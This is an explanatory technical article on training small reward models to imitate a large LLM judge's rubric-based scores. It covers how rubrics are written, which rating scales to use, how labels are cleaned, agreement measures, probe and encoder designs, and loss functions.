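# Training a small reward model on a large judge's scores: method, accuracy, cost and interpretability

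## Judges, reward models and distillation

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Given a question, an answer and some written requirements, it returns a score. Developers use these scores to pick training data, monitor systems in use and train other models, and they may need millions of them. To get that many, they can have the large model grade a sample, then train a much smaller model to predict the grades. The smaller model scores everything else quickly and cheaply, but it usually returns only numbers, without reasons. Below, *large judge* means the grading model and *small scorer* means the model trained to imitate it.

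### What a large judge does

The technique's common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). One of the paper's grading prompts instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, compare the answer with a reference answer, and explain its evaluation before rating the answer from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract.

A *rubric* makes the request more specific. It is a set of *criteria*, often with a weight for each. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why ice floats on water, in two sentences at most. The reply is that ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water, and that it is less dense because freezing traps air bubbles in it. The part about density is right and the part about bubbles is wrong. A rubric for this question might hold three criteria:

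- the answer states that ice is less dense than liquid water (weight 5);
- the answer traces this to the open arrangement of molecules in an ice crystal (weight 3);
- the answer has no more than two sentences (weight 2).

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge the prompt, the answer and a single criterion at a time. It returns a yes or a no, or a probability of yes. For the ice answer the verdicts should come out as yes, no, yes. A weighted average then turns them into an overall score. With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

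$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

which here gives (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. They also tried handing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

Judging one answer with a large model costs almost nothing, but the cost adds up in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and is trained towards the kind that earned more. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, with rubrics of typically 7 to 20 criteria. Judging one criterion at a time would take 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt, or roughly 2 to 6 million for a single pass through 20,000 prompts. The model's answers change as it trains, so new answers need new verdicts. Putting the whole rubric into one request saves less than the drop in requests suggests. For one judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), it cut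 the cost by only about 45%, probably because the judge still writes something about every criterion.

Filtering web text can be an even bigger job. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million. In monitoring, the judge has to run on every reply a deployed system gives, perhaps while the user waits.

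### Reward models

A *reward model* is a model that gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to rank answers or to train another model. The usual construction, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from an ordinary language model. Such a model converts its input into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and a final layer converts those into probabilities for the next piece of text. The developer removes that final layer and puts a small *head* in its place, whose output is a single number:

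$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\phi$ is the list of activations (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) and $\eta$ is an equally long list of weights learned in training. Computing a score takes one pass through the network and doesn't require generating any text. Developers can train the whole network along with the head, or freeze the language model and train only the head, which is then called a *probe*.

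Training needs labels, and for most reward models the labels have been comparisons: given two answers to the same prompt, which is better? The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the other answer $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

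The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If both answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A score of 3 could therefore belong to an excellent answer or to the better of two bad ones. The scores work for picking the best of several answers to one question, but they are poorly suited to filtering out answers below a fixed standard. The loss also doesn't account for how much better the preferred answer was, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-Distiller*.

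Absolute scores avoid both problems. If every answer has its own score $s$, the reward model can be trained to give an output $r$ close to it, for instance by minimising the squared error $(r - s)^2$. A 4 then means whatever the rating scale defines it to mean. However, absolute scores are coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), people rated answers on a five-point scale and also compared them in pairs. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating.

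It is less clear how much this matters for the finished reward model. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences scored 91.5%. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the ratings model and gave strong preferences more weight scored 93.7%. The two kinds of label therefore seem to carry partly different information, but the difference in accuracy is small.

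### Distillation

All of those labels came from people. In *distillation*, they come from a larger model, the teacher, and a student model, usually small, learns to reproduce its outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They pointed out that the teacher's output probabilities, called *soft targets*, carry information about which things resemble each other that a bare label lacks. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels a photo of a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to the wrong labels, and it gives more to "garbage truck" than to "carrot".

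To make the tiny probabilities count, Hinton and colleagues divided the network's raw outputs $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher $T$ gives a flatter distribution. On images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, the student's training images included no 3s, but it still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test correctly after a single number in it was adjusted.

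People now use "distillation" more loosely. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert separates the technical sense, matching the teacher's full distribution, from the everyday sense, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Training on a judge's scores can be distillation in either sense. If the developer can see the judge's probability for each possible rating, the student can learn from those probabilities. If the judge returns only "yes" or "7", the student gets a hard label without the probabilities behind it.

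A small reward model trained on a judge's scores learns the judge's mistakes along with its correct judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and AI labels are the reverse. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, does not, and training on more labels from the same judge reinforces it.

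### Three kinds of output

A scorer can return one number, a list of *sub-scores* (one per criterion), or a score with a written explanation. Here is the ice answer graded in all three ways, with made-up figures:

| Output | Result for the ice answer |
|---|---|
| One number | 0.71 |
| Sub-scores | Density 0.97, crystal structure 0.08, length 0.99 (weighted average 0.71) |
| Score with a written explanation | "Lower density is the right reason. The answer then blames trapped air, when the cause is the open structure of the crystal. It keeps to two sentences. Score: 0.7." |

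The single number doesn't show what went wrong. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) criticises both ordinary reward models and judges that give one overall rating for combining several qualities into one opaque figure. The sub-scores show that the fault is in the account of the crystal, but only the text mentions air. Sub-scores also cover only the criteria that somebody thought to write. No criterion in this rubric penalises false statements, so an answer that stopped after "less dense" would earn the same marks as the one with the bubbles.

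If the criteria stay the same from answer to answer, adding sub-scores to a small scorer takes almost no extra compute, since the head just needs more outputs. A written explanation needs a model that generates text token by token. Wang and colleagues built both types from the same base model. On RewardBench, the one-number model scored 93.0%, and a model with five sub-scores (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) was only slightly less accurate, at 92.4%. A model that wrote out a comparison of the two answers before naming the better one scored 88.1%. That result is harder to generalise from, because the model learned to write comparisons from human justifications for fewer than 7,000 pairs of answers.

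### AI-generated labels from 2022 to 2026

The first reward models to use AI labels were trained on comparisons between replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model two replies to a harmful request and asked which better fitted a written principle. They then trained a reward model on a mix of these harmlessness labels and human labels for helpfulness. Human guidance on harmlessness consisted of around ten principles, and they described the procedure as distilling a model's interpretation of those principles.

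In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback to test whether AI labels could replace human ones. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 model compared pairs of answers, and a very small version learned to predict the results. They kept the large model's probabilities, so a label could be 0.6 to 0.4 instead of just naming the better answer. Human evaluators were evenly split between summaries from a system trained this way and summaries from one trained on human labels.

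They also skipped the reward model and used a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 directly as the reward. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a system with a distilled reward model and a labelling model of the same size, which is evidence against distillation. A likely reason is that the reward model learns from answers the system gave before training, and the system's answers become less like those as training goes on.

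AI ratings of single texts soon became training data as well, in datasets such as UltraFeedback (2023). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) applied the idea to web pages. It had Llama-3-70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, used 410,000 of the scores to train a head on a small frozen model, and ran the resulting model over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

As of 2026, training a small model on a large judge's scores is routine in some fields and still new in others. Idahl, Droste and colleagues write in *propella-1* (2026) that data selection for web text has come to rely mostly on single scores from small classifiers. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) uses the same method for Hindi, with 320,000 documents graded by the large judge, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) uses it for Portuguese, with 700,000. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses three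 small scorers, for coherence, information value and educational quality.

Zhou and colleagues call distilling preferences from language models a standard practice in training reward models. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method and puts its cost at under a cent per label, compared with a dollar or more for a human label, but adds that the leading companies still prize their human preference data. Distillation seems less common in rubric-based reinforcement learning, where, according to Xie and colleagues, existing work mainly relies on commercial models or on large judges that generate text. These are practitioners' impressions rather than counts, but they are broadly consistent.

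### Measures of agreement

To test a small scorer, developers compare its output with a reference, either the large judge's scores or human ratings. Four measures come up again and again:

- *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the reference or, for pairs of answers, the share in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.
- *Macro-F1* works out, for each label separately, a balance between how often the scorer is right when it gives that label and how many of the label's true cases it finds, and then averages the labels equally.
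- *Rank correlation* (Spearman's or Kendall's) measures how far two scorers put the same answers in the same order, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.
- *Calibration error* is the average gap between the probabilities that a scorer states and how often it turns out to be right.

Macro-F1 matters when one label is much more common than the other. If answers satisfy 90% of the criteria, a scorer that always returns "yes" has an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro-F1 of 0.47.

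Any of these numbers can measure either fidelity or validity, depending on the reference. *Fidelity* is how closely the small scorer agrees with the large judge. *Validity* is how closely a score agrees with the quality that its users want to measure, which they usually check against human ratings. The FineWeb team chose its final classifier by its F1 score on held-out pages, with Llama's scores as the ground truth, which tests only fidelity. Xie and colleagues also trained and tested on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they warn that these are a working reference and not human truth, and they checked 600 of them by hand. Weighted by the importance of each criterion, their own verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's 90.9% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. A small scorer with perfect fidelity to GPT-4o would disagree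 with the human verdicts in all the same cases.

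## Collecting scores from the large judge

A developer produces training labels by writing the criteria, gathering answers, having the large judge score them and cleaning the results. A badly worded criterion or an odd rating scale affects every score the small reward model later gives.

### Writing the criteria

Take the criterion "the answer is scientifically accurate". It leaves the judge to decide what accuracy requires, and two judges may decide differently. For the question about why ice floats, a developer could replace it with two checks:

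- the answer states that water expands as it freezes;
- the answer gives no cause for the lower density other than the open arrangement of molecules in the crystal.

The second check catches the trapped air bubbles, which the original rubric let through.

Rewriting of this kind can make judges far more consistent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 when they rated answers on a few abstract dimensions to 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. This measures agreement among language models rather than with people, so the judges could still share a mistake. Some requirements can't be made checkable. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) discarded about 6% of the human-written criteria for research reports and coding work that they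 started with, because those criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable. One example is a demand for the "most up-to-date" information that doesn't specify a date.

Writing criteria by hand for thousands of questions is slow, so developers often have a language model write them. But criteria written from the question alone can make a judge less accurate. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-4o picking the better of two answers to hard questions from the JudgeBench benchmark. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without criteria, 42.9% with criteria it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% when it had seen sample answers before writing the criteria.

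Their own method, *recursive rubric decomposition*, goes further:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes some criteria, 7.4 on average.
2. A judge checks each criterion against the eight answers. If more than two answers meet it, it is too coarse to tell them apart, and the model proposes two narrower criteria.
3. Filters discard a new criterion if it favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's, contradicts an existing criterion, or shares 70% or more of its meaning with one.
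4. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. By then there are usually about 20 criteria.

Finally, the method adjusts the weights so that criteria whose verdicts rise and fall together don't count several times over. The mathematics behind this also explains why overlap is a problem. If $m$ criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, they are worth as much as

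$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, seven criteria are worth 3.2 independent ones, 20 are worth 4.2, and no number is worth more than 5.

The full method raised GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench to 73.3%, or to 70.0% with equal weights, so most of the recovery from 42.9% came from showing the model some answers before it wrote the criteria. Splitting did more for Llama 3.1 405B. That judge scored 57.4% without a rubric, 56.0% with criteria written with sample answers, and 64.8% with the full method.

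Splitting can also go too far. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user wants a sales email that is as short as possible. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one has 30 and replaces the word limit with a vaguer call for concise language. It also rewards the email for including things such as statistics, case studies, a metaphor and a free audit, so an email that met every criterion could hardly be short.

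*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the special weights. With the same weighting scheme, one judge's accuracy fell by 1.0 point and another's rose by 0.3. Telling a model to write criteria that separate good answers from bad ones barely helped, raising accuracy from 48.1% to 48.4%. Trying out candidate criteria on six answers of strong, medium and weak quality gave a larger but still small gain, to 49.9%, provided that a separate check had first removed criteria that didn't fit the task.

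A rubric can also miss a criterion. In an example from *Many Voices, One Reward*, a user wants the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single viewpoint rewards an answer for listing all the companies. In the paper's method, a model writes criteria in five roles, including user, domain expert and linguist. The combined rubric rewards an answer for admitting that the task is impractical. On RewardBench 2, where the judge must find the best of four answers, GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.5% with five-role rubrics and 64.4% with single-role ones. The method removes only exact duplicates, on the view that a point several roles raise probably deserves extra weight, though Shen and colleagues would call that double counting.

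### Gathering answers

The answers should resemble those that the small scorer will later grade and range from very good to very bad. A scorer that has seen only good answers has no examples of failure to learn from. Similarly, it learns nothing from a criterion that every answer meets. Shen and colleagues' instructions for writing criteria include the rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of them.

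The answers should also come from several models. If all the good answers come from one model, the small scorer can learn to recognise that model's style instead of quality. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) drew on 17 models and picked four at random for each question. It included models of different sizes from the same family so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers.

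Even a varied collection can have very few answers at some score levels. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 400 score 5, 450 score 4, 100 score 3, 30 score 2 and 20 score 1. A scorer that gave every answer the average score, 4.18, would be off by only 0.66 points on average. But it would overrate the 20 worst answers by more than 3 points each, and those may be the ones the developer most wants to catch.

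The best remedy for a shortage of bad answers is to find more, for instance by sampling from weaker models. Developers can also make them by damaging good answers. To test judges, Qian and colleagues took answers that met every criterion and made small edits that violated chosen criteria, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Another option is to count rare examples more heavily in training, or drop some of the common ones. But a scorer trained on a balanced set will tend to predict bad answers too often, so the test set should keep the natural proportions.

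### Choosing a scale

The simplest way to query the judge is to ask a yes/no question. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, uses 48,562 yes/no criteria written by doctors, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI, compared yes/no grading with a three-level version that allowed partial credit. Judges' agreement with people, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels. Part of that gap arises because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three, but partial credit didn't improve the judges' agreement with people.

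About five levels seems a reasonable default for scoring qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that people and language models agreed most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a five-point scale made judges modestly more reliable, and a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. *PersistBench* (2026) also chose five points after testing scales of up to ten, but on only 30 samples. Longer scales can also require more compute because, as *RubriX* (2026) notes, the judge has to reprocess the description of every level each time it grades.

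The main evidence for finer scales comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). They had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, using three prompts and four scales, and converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave an average error of 0.44 points against human ratings, while scales from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3 gave 0.55. Some of this difference may arise because the human ratings were averages over 10 to 15 people, and whole numbers on the seven-point scales can't exactly match an average such as 3.4. Judges using the −3 to 3 scale also overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the range. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points.

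Even the direction of the scale affects a judge's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions of the levels but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6 - s$. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same grades either way. Because a judge's scores can vary between identical runs, they also ran the normal scale twice. When GPT-4o-mini graded summaries, its scores from the two normal runs matched 90% of the time, but its normal and converted scores matched only 65% of the time. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the scale caused more disagreement than repeating the same prompt.

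Averaging scores from the two directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases but doubled the cost. The gains were small, at most 0.04 in rank correlation, and some of that may come simply from averaging two scores. Using one direction throughout the training set is probably enough for most projects.

### Wording and batching the requests

More detailed instructions don't reliably make a judge more accurate, but they can change the kind of mistakes it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models mark exam answers as correct or incorrect, with the right answer provided. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. A small scorer trained on the minimal-prompt labels would probably also err towards leniency.

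The best wording also depends on the judge. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt, which required each criterion to be explicitly and completely satisfied, on records of AI coding sessions. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A developer therefore has to test a prompt with the judge that will use it and compare the results with some human labels. Low reasoning effort did no harm in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, which suggests that labelling doesn't always need the most expensive setting.

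The large judge can score one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. The software framework *Autorubric* (2026) gives every criterion its own request, partly to limit halo effects, where a good impression on one criterion lifts the scores on others. Peng and colleagues measured how batching, or putting several criteria in one request, affects accuracy. For research reports of about 7,000 tokens, batching raised or lowered accuracy only slightly. For coding records of about 49,000 tokens, every model they tested did worse once a request held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Batching therefore looks like a sensible saving for short answers but risky for long records.

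When a judge evaluates criteria one at a time, it helps to state which broader quality each belongs to. In Qian and colleagues' test with damaged answers, this raised the share of cases in which a judge found the broken criterion and no other from 26.8% to 30.8% for one judge and from 33.9% to 37.3% for another. The test is strict, because one wrong verdict anywhere in the rubric counts as a failure, but the results suggest that complete sets of verdicts often contain a mistake.

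Some criteria describe bad behaviour. Under the batch prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge is to mark such a criterion as true if the behaviour is present, so the criterion needs a negative weight to count against the answer.

### Repeated samples and token probabilities

A single rating is a random draw from the judge's probabilities for the next token, so a judge that returns "4" could return "3" on another run. Some providers let users see these probabilities. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use them to compute a *probability-weighted score*. They take the probability $q_k$ of each digit $k$ from 1 to 5, rescale so that the five add up to 1, and average the digits:

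$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} q_j}, \qquad E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Suppose the judge gives "3" a probability of 0.38, "4" 0.475 and "5" 0.095, with the remaining 0.05 on tokens that aren't digits. Dividing by 0.95 gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the score is

$$E = 3(0.4) + 4(0.5) + 5(0.1) = 3.7$$

For a second answer the rescaled probabilities might be 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35, which gives 4.3. The most likely rating is 4 in both cases, but the weighted scores show that the second answer is better.

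Liu and colleagues chose a five-level scale because each rating has to fit in one token and they could read the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. Their judges returned only a rating. If a judge writes an explanation first, the explanation may already determine the rating, and the token probabilities are then a poor guide to what rating another run would give. Repeated sampling avoids this problem and also works with providers that hide the probabilities.

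Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on RewardBench 2. The judge rated each of four answers separately from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as an error. They also tried adding a one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question, such as valid reasoning for mathematics. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

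| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One rating, added criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of 8 ratings | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of 8 ratings, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

The combined gain is 11.9 points. The paper's headline figure of 13.5 points is less meaningful because it compares Claude Haiku 4.5 with the starting score of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three ratings. With eight ratings and the added criterion, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini also reached 81.5%, at only 1.2 times the cost of a single rating from the full model.

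Much of the improvement from averaging probably comes from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of cases to 4.5% with eight ratings, so it may not carry over to training labels. Since random errors tend to average out over a large training set, the same money might be better spent on labeling new answers. Averaging is easier to justify for the test set, where noisy labels make the small scorer look worse than it is.

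### Cleaning the labels

Some replies contain no usable score. Lail and Markham took the last whole number in each reply as the score, and repeated the request up to three times if the reply didn't end with a number from 1 to 10. Content filters also refused some requests, and these refusals are unlikely to be random. If the judge refuses to grade answers about weapons and the developer drops those answers, the small scorer gets no training on answers of that kind.

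The next check is *blind re-grading*, in which the judge grades a sample again without seeing its first score or which model wrote the answer. Large differences between the two scores are a sign of vague criteria or unreliable labels. For comparison, in Kim and colleagues' repeated runs at the most deterministic setting, judges gave the same score both times in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

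A second judge can find errors that the first one makes consistently. Peng and colleagues compared three leading models and found that their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding records. Liu and colleagues used such disagreement in reinforcement learning with medical questions. Averaging two judges' ratings produced a model that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, below the 0.338 from the better judge alone. When they ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

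It is less clear whether the same filter would help a small scorer. Judges tend to disagree about hard cases, and a scorer trained without those cases has no examples of them to learn from. If there is time, sending those answers to a person is safer than deleting them. Deleting them from the test set would also make the scorer look more accurate than it is.

The last step is a human audit of a random sample, whose size depends on how precisely the developer needs to know the error rate. Peng and colleagues' labelling procedure is a good example to follow. Two groups of people independently labelled all 2,458 verdicts and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the team settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per verdict, which explains why many projects skip it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation papers, which found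 that fewer than 8% of those using a language model as a judge had explicitly checked it against human judgment.

### UltraFeedback and later datasets

UltraFeedback set the early pattern for collecting AI ratings separately for each criterion. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions and 255,864 answers, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described each score level and showed all four answers to an instruction together, so that GPT-4 would rate them by the same standard. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for each score. In a separate request, it critiqued each answer and gave it an overall rating.

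They then trained reward models with 13 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of human preferences. A model trained only on the average of the four sub-scores agreed with people 66.8% of the time. Adding other public preference data raised this to 71.0%. Replacing the sub-scores in that mixture with GPT-4's overall ratings gave 69.9%. This is only weak evidence that rating each criterion separately gives better labels, because GPT-4 saw four answers at once when giving the sub-scores but only one when giving the overall rating.

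UltraFeedback applies the same four criteria to every question, which suits a small scorer with a fixed set of outputs. Several later datasets instead have criteria written for each question. They include HealthBench, ResearchRubrics (2,593 criteria), and the medical and scientific collections that Gunjal and colleagues released with *Rubrics as Rewards*. These datasets mainly supply questions and criteria, so a developer training a small scorer on them still has to generate answers and pay for a large judge to grade them.

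## Training the small scorer

Once the labels are clean, the developer decides how much of a small language model to train and which loss to use. The first choice depends mainly on how many labels there are and whether the rubric is likely to change. The loss depends on the form of the labels, which can be points on a scale, separate levels, or differences between two answers.

### Three designs

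The most direct design trains a reward model on the judge's scores instead of on comparisons. Training adjusts both the network and its *regression head*, the part that predicts a number, to bring the output closer to the judge's score. To save memory, developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the network's layers. These usually have at most about 1% as many weights as the model. The head can also output a probability for each level of a fixed scale or, as in the reward model ArmoRM, several sub-scores at once.

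A probe, whose network stays frozen, takes four steps to train:

1. The developer gives the small model a grading prompt with the question, the answer and the criterion.
2. The model reads the prompt once, without writing a reply, and the developer saves its activations.
3. A simple rule, such as averaging over all the tokens, reduces the activations to one list of numbers per answer.
4. A linear or logistic regression learns to predict the judge's scores from those lists.

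Since the model never changes, the developer can compute its activations once and then fit hundreds of different probes to them with little extra computation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) points out that freezing the model also prevents it from forgetting what it knew.

A head with five outputs has nowhere to put a sixth level, and it knows the existing levels only by their numbers. A level-matching encoder avoids this by reading a description of each level. *RubriX* builds one from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model reads the conversation, the answer and the criterion together, and reads each level description separately. It turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. Two small trained networks, $f$ for the answers and $g$ for the levels, map the embeddings to lists of 512 numbers.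 The score of level $k$ is 100 times the cosine similarity of the two lists, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, and the scores then become probabilities:

$$s_k = 100\cos\big(f(x), g(\ell_k)\big), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose an answer's similarities to three levels are 0.62, 0.64 and 0.61. Multiplying them by 100 gives scores of 62, 64 and 61, which convert to probabilities of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. The multiplication turns small differences in similarity into much larger differences in probability.

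### Losses

For a scorer that returns a single number, the usual loss is the squared error between its output $r$ and the judge's score $s$. An error of two points adds four times as much to the loss as an error of one. The same loss works for fractional scores, such as the probability-weighted ones.

A scorer that returns a probability for each level usually trains with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct level $y$:

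$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y$$

The cross-entropy loss is 0.36 if the scorer gives the correct level a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other levels. In an example from *TRACT* (2025), an answer's true score is 1, and cross-entropy penalises a prediction of 5 no more than a prediction of 2.

The *ranked probability score* takes the order of the levels into account. It compares cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability $P_k$ that the level is $k$ or lower:

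$$L_{\text{RPS}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(P_k - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\big)^2$$

$K$ is the number of levels, and $\mathbf{1}[y \le k]$ equals 1 if the true level is $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true level is 4 out of 5, so the correct cumulative values for levels 1 to 4 are 0, 0, 0, 1. A scorer that puts all its probability on level 3 gives 0, 0, 1, 1. One of the four values is wrong, so the loss is 1/4 = 0.25. If it puts all its probability on level 1, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Three values are wrong, so the loss is 3/4 = 0.75.

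*REAL* (2026) describes another remedy, regression-aware fine-tuning, which averages the levels by their probabilities and takes the squared error of that average. This also respects the order, but it can't distinguish a confident 4 from an even split between 3 and 5:

| Prediction when the true level is 4 | Cross-entropy | Ranked probability score | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
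| All on level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All on level 3 | infinite | 0.25 | 1 |
| All on level 1 | infinite | 0.75 | 9 |
| Half on level 3, half on level 5 | infinite | 0.125 | 0 |

RubriX adds the ranked probability score to the cross-entropy loss. The ranked score is usually much smaller, so with a fixed weight it might have almost no influence. The training program therefore keeps a running average of each loss and multiplies the ranked score by the ratio of the cross-entropy average to the ranked score average, so that each loss contributes about half of the total.

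When the data consist of pairs of answers with a score for each, *margin regression* trains on the difference. Zhou and colleagues write it as

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \Big(\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big] - \big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

Margin regression trains the student to match how much higher the judge scored one answer than another. If the judge gave the two answers 8 and 5, the student's scores should also differ by 3, and a difference of either 1 or 5 gives a squared error of 4. The Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.31 for a difference of 1 and 0.01 for a difference of 5, and would keep falling as the difference grew. Margin regression still fixes only the differences between scores, so its scores are no better suited to a fixed pass mark than Bradley-Terry scores are.

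### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Squared error has a property that explains much of what a small scorer can and can't learn. Let $S$ be the judge's score for an input $x$. It varies from run to run, with an average of $m(x)$. If the student returns $r$, its error can be split into two parts, $r - S = (r - m(x)) + (m(x) - S)$. When we square this and average over runs, the cross term disappears, because $m(x) - S$ averages to zero. What remains is

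$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - S)^2 \mid x\big] = \big(r - m(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(S \mid x)$$

The variance doesn't depend on the student's output, so the loss is smallest when $r = m(x)$, that is, when the student returns the judge's average score for each input.

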